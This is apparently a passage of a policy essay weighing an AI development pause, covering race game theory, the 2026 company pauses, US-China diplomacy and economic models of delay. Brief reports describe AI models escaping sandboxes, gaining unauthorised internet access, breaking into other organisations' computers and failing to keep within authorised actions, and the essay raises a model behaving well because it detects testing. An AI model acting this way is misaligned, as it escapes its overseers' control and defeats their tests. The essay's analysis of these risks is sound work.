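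A government might also adopt only the parts of a plan that suit it. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 and, to compensate, require them to publish their research. Alexander, who supports the plan, admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban and leave out the rest. He also points to surveillance that people already tolerate. Banks monitor ordinary payments, and OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Some critics of chip rules are therefore inconsistent, but someone who dislikes the existing surveillance can reasonably object to more.

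Even a government with no scruples might not be able to enforce an AI restriction forever. MIRI considers it unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and says that trying would be morally undesirable.

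## Would others carry on if some stopped?

Inspectors can count chips only where a government lets them in, and governments will do that only if they want a restriction. In More's view, many never would, because anyone who stopped would fall behind those who continued. Amodei (2026) makes a similar objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, even though he wants AI companies to slow down. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

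### Companies and countries

A government can make all the companies in its country slow down at once. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wants common standards so that a company that spends longer on safety does not lose out to faster competitors. A national law could set those standards. No authority can impose them on both the United States and China, so the two countries would have to reach an agreement and check that the other kept to it.

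Without a law, companies could still try to agree among themselves. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Agreement might be hard to reach, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman later said laboratories need not wait for an antitrust exemption before giving the public more assurance. He added that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping.

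Companies also influence each other without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This recruiting pressure could plausibly spread a fairly undemanding practice, such as admitting outside evaluators, but a long halt would hurt employees and investors far more.

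If a law bound every American company, they would only have to fear losing to foreign ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with American regulation rather than wait for an international deal. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months, and that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay shorter than the American lead would leave the United States ahead even if China did not slow down. A longer delay would need either Chinese cooperation or some reason to think that Chinese developers could not get far without American models to learn from. The blogger thezvi leans towards thinking that they could not, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

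### When it pays to race

Grace uses a simple game to ask whether a rival's work on AI is a good reason to join in. Two players each have something worth 10 units. Building powerful AI costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and everyone survives, the builder takes the other's 10. If both build and survive, neither takes anything. But if anybody builds, there is a probability $p$ that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. A sole builder can therefore expect

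$$-1+10(1-p)-10p=9-20p.$$

The other expected payoffs are calculated in the same way. The table gives them for one player, and the game is the same for the other player.

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | $-1-10p$ | $9-20p$ |
| Hold back | $-10$ | $0$ |

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice when $9-20p > 0$, which means $p$ is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is the better choice when $-1-10p > -10$, which means $p$ is below 0.9. Grace works out only the case where $p$ is 0.5, but both thresholds follow from her payoffs.

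When $p$ is below 0.45, each player builds regardless of what the other does, and both end up with less than the 0 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would help both players, but each would be tempted to cheat, so it would need inspections and penalties. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best by copying the other. If both are holding back, neither has a reason to start building, so a treaty would mainly have to reassure them. Above 0.9, neither player builds even if the other does, so they need no treaty, just as people need none to avoid eating sand (Grace's comparison).

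Reassurance can be hard to provide, however. Suppose that one player thinks there is a chance $q$ that the other will build. In the middle range, building is then the better choice if

$$q>\frac{20p-9}{10p}.$$

When $p$ is 0.5, a player should build if the other is at least 20 per cent likely to build. So a player who is 75 per cent sure that the other will hold back should still build, even though building has an even chance of destroying everything. When $p$ is 0.75, the player should hold back unless the other is at least 80 per cent likely to build. Two governments that both thought AI very dangerous could therefore still race because neither trusted the other enough.

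Grace says that she made up the numbers, and that human extinction is obviously worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If destruction costs each player 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 0.45 to about 0.08. The upper one stays at 0.9, because once the other player is certain to build, joining in does not change the risk of destruction, and so the size of the loss does not affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds, in a model where the winner gains a sizeable advantage, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

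This result assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each project instead has its own independent chance $p$ of destroying everything, and destruction is a loss of 100 units, the upper threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.09. A player who puts the risk at 10 per cent should then hold back even if the other is building. As with More's claim about partial restraint, much depends on whether the main danger is loss of control. If it is, a second laboratory adds another chance of an accident, so a reckless rival is a much weaker reason to race.

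The two sides may also disagree about $p$. Suppose, in Grace's original game, that the American government puts it at 0.6 and the Chinese government at 0.2. China then builds whatever the Americans do. If the Americans know this, they build too, although they think building is more likely than not to end in disaster and would have held back if China had shared their fears, so the less worried side decides for both. The same thing can happen by mistake if both governments put the risk at 0.6 but each believes the other puts it at 0.2. Either way, a government would do more good by convincing its rival of the danger than by getting ahead.

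In a more complicated model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. One side spends all its effort on speed. The other has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it neglects safety and no chance if it works only on safety, but half the value of its safety work carries over to its rival. It still does best to work only on safety, because making the rival's AI half safe is worth more than the chance of winning. This result depends heavily on how much of the safety work carries over, and a rival in a hurry might ignore the research. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that the right speed isn't obvious.

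*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a state's own interest, because it increases several risks, its benefits may be smaller than people think, and it makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Models like these can support almost any policy with suitably chosen numbers. They are more useful for showing that "China will do it anyway" is an incomplete argument, because it leaves out how dangerous the technology is and whether a second builder makes things worse.

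### What rivals know about each other

Inspections would reassure rivals that nobody was cheating, but they might also reveal how close the race was. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that knowledge affects safety. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

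When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both make a disaster more likely. With $\mu$ at 1.5 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent with two teams and 70 per cent with five.

If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, $e$, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 with full enmity gives a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. For two teams with $\mu$ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible leads.

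| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other and how much they can gain by cutting corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that public knowledge is more dangerous only in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In other races, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm when rivals discover that they are close. *information in risky technology races*, a forum post, warns against relying too much on any one model, including its own.

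If Amodei's estimates are right, American companies are nearly level and China is somewhat further behind. Publishing everyone's capabilities might intensify the race between companies but ease the one between countries. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes an agreement harder to reach. A government that wanted a treaty would probably have to accept the risk that inspectors would reveal a close race.

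### What companies stopped in 2026

AI companies did stop some of their own work in 2026, without waiting for rivals to do the same.

| When | Company | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | About two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
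| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date at the time of the announcement |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

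Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The pause was narrower than that title suggests, since by OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it covered reinforcement learning, which is training through rewards, for models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of such training. It restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, six days later.

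In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

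OpenAI said that this pause hurt its competitive position. No rival appears to have joined the pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after it began. Anthropic had presumably finished training that model earlier, so the release isn't evidence that it sped up to take advantage. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. That decision kept the model from the public but did not require OpenAI to stop developing it.

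Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of the simulated settings in which models practise tasks for rewards, and had stopped letting outsiders run cybersecurity tests. This overlapped with OpenAI's pause, but both companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' computers, so the companies were more likely responding to similar accidents than matching each other's restraint. Meta also said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

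The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident had prompted it. The company moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

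Much of Anthropic's other work continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says smaller research projects went on, although the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November and that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing to investors, before it sold shares to the public. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing could bring legal trouble.

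Six weeks is between about 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei calls that substantial, and the delay may set Anthropic back further than the same delay would have a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year before. But the delay does not stop all improvement, since better methods found in the meantime can go into the next run. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, though it cannot determine how much of the rise was due to the announcement, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

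These cases show that a company can stop despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop for long. The pauses in training lasted days or weeks, left most of the business running, and were mostly shorter than the gaps between competitors. Holding back Mythos was a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But no company has yet had to choose between continuing a pause and falling permanently behind. In Grace's game, such a company would have been slow to build, which is different from holding back.

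### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. Anthropic once promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It weakened that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

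Such clauses are reasonable, because withholding a dangerous capability may protect nobody if a rival has already released it. But two companies with such clauses can gradually loosen their rules in response to each other. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which every team slightly reduces its precautions until the danger may be very high. OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, since the rival's standard could keep falling.

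A laboratory can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training. Fudan University, in Shanghai, described the initiative in a commentary as having strict limitations. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did so as one "that never has to be kept", because one rival never would. That is too dismissive if the danger falls in the middle range of Grace's game, where "we will stop if you do" is the right offer. But the offer is worth little unless every serious competitor accepts it and someone can check that they have stopped.

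The November delay did not depend on rivals, though Anthropic alone will decide when to end it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. He does not make this depend on competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the weakened policy of February.

Amodei opposes a pause because AI has great benefits, because he thinks people can build it safely, and because he fears authoritarian states. Only the last reason is about rivals. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about coordination, and inspectors might help to settle it. If he wouldn't, the argument about China is only part of his case, and better inspections would not change his mind.

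### Washington and Beijing

The American government does not support a general slowdown. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and not legally binding.

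China's government has also paired development with safety in its official statements. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and called for a balance between development and security. A month later, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. China does restrict particular uses of AI. For example, rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. But such rules could coexist with very rapid progress in the most advanced AI.

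After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The dialogue and the reporting channel are useful steps, but neither requires anyone to slow down.

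Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Keeping the controls would protect the American lead during a slowdown, which would make a slowdown easier for Washington to accept. But it could also make Beijing less willing to agree, because Chinese officials might see a plan to keep China behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Grace points out that China is also in an excellent position to propose that both countries restrict AI, if only fear of China prevents the United States from doing so.

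The incident channel could eventually make such an offer more likely. A report that a system had escaped its developers' control would be evidence about $p$, and it would be most useful to the less worried government. But governments do not always report their accidents honestly. The Soviet Union lied about the one at Sverdlovsk, and a country ahead in AI would have similar reasons to hide a failure.

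## When is delay worth what it costs?

Even if every rival agreed to stop, the delay would harm people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence would soon prevent most of them, a one-month pause could lead to millions of deaths. This is a technophile's best argument against a pause, and it is easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims. Similarly, when someone dies of a heart attack that a drug still under review would have prevented, the death certificate records only a heart attack, whereas doctors and lawyers hear about it when a harmful drug kills someone.

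### The unseen victims of drug regulation

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky quotes figures on the effects of slow drug approval in the United States. According to these figures, the FDA prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 a year by delaying good ones. If so, caution harms between 4 and 24 people for each one it protects. The figures also leave out drugs that companies never developed because approval takes too long and costs too much.

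The yearly totals are probably ten times too high. They closely match estimates that Dale Gieringer, a policy analyst, published in the Cato Journal in 1985, which he appears to have given per decade. A toll of 120,000 a year would have been about one in twenty American deaths in 2008, and it is hard to believe that delays to new drugs alone caused that many. The error does not change the ratio, since it inflates both sides equally, but the ratio is old. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and by the 2010s it was approving most new drugs sooner than European regulators did.

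The bias towards caution probably does carry over to AI, because the victims of delay would be just as hard to see. The ratio is harder to apply. Gieringer could estimate it because patients in other countries had already taken the delayed drugs, but there is no world with superintelligence to compare with ours. A bad drug also harms only the people who take it before doctors notice. According to a reader's figures that Yudkowsky repeats, thalidomide caused about 10,000 malformed births worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where it never went on sale. That was a terrible failure, but governments could withdraw the drug. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 82 million deaths, more than a year's deaths from all causes.

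### Trading growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the benefits and the danger into one calculation. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society that runs an advanced AI for $T$ years and then switches it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, and each year there is a chance $d$ that everyone dies. The society ends with consumption of $c_0e^{gT}$ and survives with probability $e^{-dT}$, so it should choose the $T$ that maximises

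$$e^{-dT}\,u(c_0e^{gT}),$$

where $u$ is how good life is at a given level of consumption, and death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer makes survivors richer but makes survival less likely. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{d}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is roughly 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. The society should therefore run the AI until the ratio reaches $g/d$ and then stop.

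Jones sets $g$ at 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, and first tries $d$ at 1 per cent. He says he made up the risk figures. With these numbers the ratio has to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio is then $6+\ln c$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, which takes 40 years. If relative risk aversion is 2, utility is $7-1/c$ and the ratio is $7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher than today's.

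| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 98% |

If $d$ is 2 per cent, $g/d$ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, whichever row applies. The recommendation changes when $d$ is about 1.7 per cent. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk well enough to tell 1 per cent from 2, so a person with logarithmic utility can't use this model to decide between running the AI for 40 years and never starting it.

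Higher risk aversion makes such a difference because it puts a ceiling on what wealth can do for anyone. The formula $7-1/c$ gives 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. Jones tests this in a second model, where the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. A society with risk aversion of 2 should refuse infinite consumption if the chance of extinction is above 7.1 per cent. (The limit would be twice as high if ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year were not going to make people much richer anyway.)

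Longer life raises the acceptable risk of extinction far more than faster growth does. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 per cent to 26.5 per cent with risk aversion of 3. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra money does when people get richer, and Jones notes that they are in the same units as the risk. More's emphasis on ageing is therefore a much better argument for speed than the explosive growth that Barnett expects.

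Averages hide a conflict between richer and poorer people. On the curve for a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for the same growth. If poorer people would share in the growth, they have more reason to gamble on AI than the well-paid people who build it or campaign against it.

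These models do not settle whether to pause. In the first, a society that switches AI off keeps all its gains and never switches it back on. In the second, the society must adopt AI now or never. Neither lets people make AI safer while they wait, though Jones acknowledges that delay may be best for as long as it lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the program that searched for the best pause length. The corrected program found that some pause was optimal under certain assumptions.

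### Adopting a technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology if it can watch for trouble along the way. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the more powerful the technology is, the more harm they will do. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. For example, if people start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if so it will strike at a rate of 10 per cent a year, then ten years without one lower that chance to about 8 per cent.

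Let $O$ and $N$ be what a sector produces with the old and the new technology. In a simplified form of their rule, the sector should switch when

$$N-O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(k-1)N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would strike, and $\eta$ is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, where $k$ is the damage per unit of new output, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

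Faster growth in the new technology is often a reason to adopt it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new technology produces 50 per cent more than the old, that $k$ is 2, $\lambda$ is 10 per cent, $\eta$ is one half, $\rho$ is 5 per cent and $g_O$ is 2 per cent. If the new technology grows at 3 per cent, the sector should switch once $\mu$ falls below 9.2 per cent. If it grows at 4 per cent, the sector should wait until $\mu$ is below 5.5 per cent. Faster growth makes a permanent mistake much worse, while a short wait sacrifices little output compared with what is still to come.

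It is best to adopt a new technology slowly at first, then faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies left to themselves will adopt it too fast if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a regulator who cannot tax each sector separately can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

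All of this applies much better to the use of AI than to research on it. The argument for going slowly also assumes that learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. That is reasonable for disinformation or cheating in schools, which people can notice early, but less so for a superintelligence, which nobody can observe before somebody builds one and which might not stay in the sector where its owner put it.

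### People alive now and people who may live later

Bostrom has given two very different answers to whether delay is worthwhile. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. On this view, delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but far fewer than extinction, which would prevent them all. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1 per cent of its future, so he concluded that such a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one part in a billion.

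That conclusion depends on three controversial assumptions: that a person who dies during the delay is replaceable by someone born later, that happiness in the distant future matters as much as happiness today, and that a civilisation which waited a million years would turn out as good as one that did not.

In 2026 Bostrom considered only people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when

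$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. These figures describe life expectancy and nothing else. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, as Bostrom himself remarks.

The comparison so far is between launching now and never launching. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then covers how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year.

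| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. The table roughly follows the rule that waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed.

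Bostrom simplifies the death rate by assuming that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives people 40 more years on average. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about one in 130 people a year, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die much later. His model therefore makes the first years of waiting about three times as deadly as they would be. With the real death rate, and some allowance for the population getting older, the eight-month wait in the table becomes almost ten years. So a person can consider only people now alive, as Bostrom does, and still favour a long pause.

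People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom notes that those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But age doesn't determine a person's view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the position he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent under present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom told a critic of his paper that he would not endorse its standpoint all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view.

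When Jones gives future generations more weight in his model and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction rises, surprisingly, above 90 per cent. But the model also assumes that society must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it deprives every later generation of a century of life. With a temporary pause, only the people who die during it would miss out. The result therefore supports building safe AI eventually, but gives little reason to hurry.

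### What can anyone learn during a pause?

A delay lowers the risk only if people do something useful with it. Hanson thinks they would learn little, because most knowledge about AI comes from experience with AI systems. Grace is more hopeful, because a year would give time for safety research, political negotiation and changes in public opinion. She also suspects that people treat any temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

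Hanson's objection is strong against a halt to all work on AI but weaker against a pause on training larger models. Researchers could keep running existing models, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause, when its own agents exposed weaknesses in its defences. But those were flaws in containing a model that already existed. A future model may fail in ways that no present one does, and no amount of work on present models would then be enough.

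Bostrom concludes from this difficulty that it is best to move quickly until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then pause before using it widely. During the pause, researchers could study the real system and use its abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year for the five years it takes to build the system. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for another year. The best pause lasts until the end of this faster decline, 1.3 years after the system is ready. The remaining risk would be about 20 per cent, a level the model treats as acceptable for people now alive.

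Those rates are assumptions, and the plan works only if developers recognise the right moment and stop. If a system is already dangerous while it is in training, or while its makers use it privately, a pause before public release comes too late. A company would also have to hold back the most valuable product in the world just when its rivals were closest. An earlier pause avoids these problems but gives researchers only weaker systems to study. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

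He would also rather wait for test results than set a date. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50. A single pass lowers the average to about 20 per cent. Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A real system might also behave well because it had worked out that it was being tested, in which case its developers would learn much less from a pass.

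### Would AI leap ahead when the pause ended?

A pause might also make AI more dangerous later, through the overhang that More warned about in 2023. Suppose that during a pause, methods improve threefold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much each year for the same money. A developer could then get 4.2 times as much out of the same budget after one year, and 74 times as much after three. If everyone used that advantage at once, society would face a much more capable system without any experience of the systems in between.

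AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for such jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when someone first broke the record in a jet-powered car. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite return to its earlier trend and soon stalled again.

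Nobody paused work on optical cables, but they look like a better match because their capacity levelled off and then jumped back to the old trend. Progress had stalled because engineers needed three improvements at once before the next design would work. The cost of building American nuclear plants fell quickly in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would make plants about ten times cheaper. If it would return costs to the old trend, they should expect a much larger fall.

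AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely, and investors and talented students move to other fields while it lasts. Even the prospect of stricter law can put inventors off. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their liability. A pause may also slow progress in the technology's main input, because its makers lose customers.

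This is useful evidence that a jump is not inevitable, but not strong evidence about AI, because most of the graphs contain no pause imposed from outside the field and so could not have shown an overhang. The point about lost customers also depends on what the pause forbids. If it covers only the largest training runs, companies will still buy chips to run their existing models, and chipmakers will keep improving the chips. A narrow pause therefore gives up fewer benefits than a broad one but probably builds up more overhang. Governments could limit the jump by raising the permitted size of a training run in steps, as long as they could still enforce the limit.

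The two most common fears about how a pause would end are that it would become permanent and that lifting it would release the overhang built up in the meantime. A permanent pause would never release its overhang, so a critic should not count both dangers in full.

### How much a delay has to achieve

A simple calculation shows what a pause would need to accomplish for people now alive. Let $p$ be the chance that AI kills everyone if developers go ahead at once, $L$ the length of the delay in years, and $m$ the share of people who die each year, about 0.76 per cent. Assume, generously to the case for speed, that a successful AI would end almost all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. If a delay lowers the risk by $r$, it improves the average person's chance of living to see a good outcome when

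$$(1-mL)(1-p+r)>1-p.$$

The table gives the smallest reduction in risk that satisfies this, in percentage points.

| Length of delay | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | Impossible | 6.6 | 4.1 |

If the initial risk is 5 per cent, a ten-year delay is too long because more than 5 per cent of people would die during it, which would outweigh the benefit of removing the risk entirely. If the risk is 1 per cent, no delay longer than about 16 months could be worthwhile. If AI would cure less than this calculation assumes, or would take decades to do it, people would lose less by waiting, so longer delays would become worthwhile.

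Caring about future generations changes these thresholds more than any plausible correction to the death rate. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a point, rather than 0.6 points. Most people care about future generations less than that reasoning assumes, but more than not at all. Even modest concern makes a delay much easier to justify, provided that the delay lowers the risk and eventually ends.

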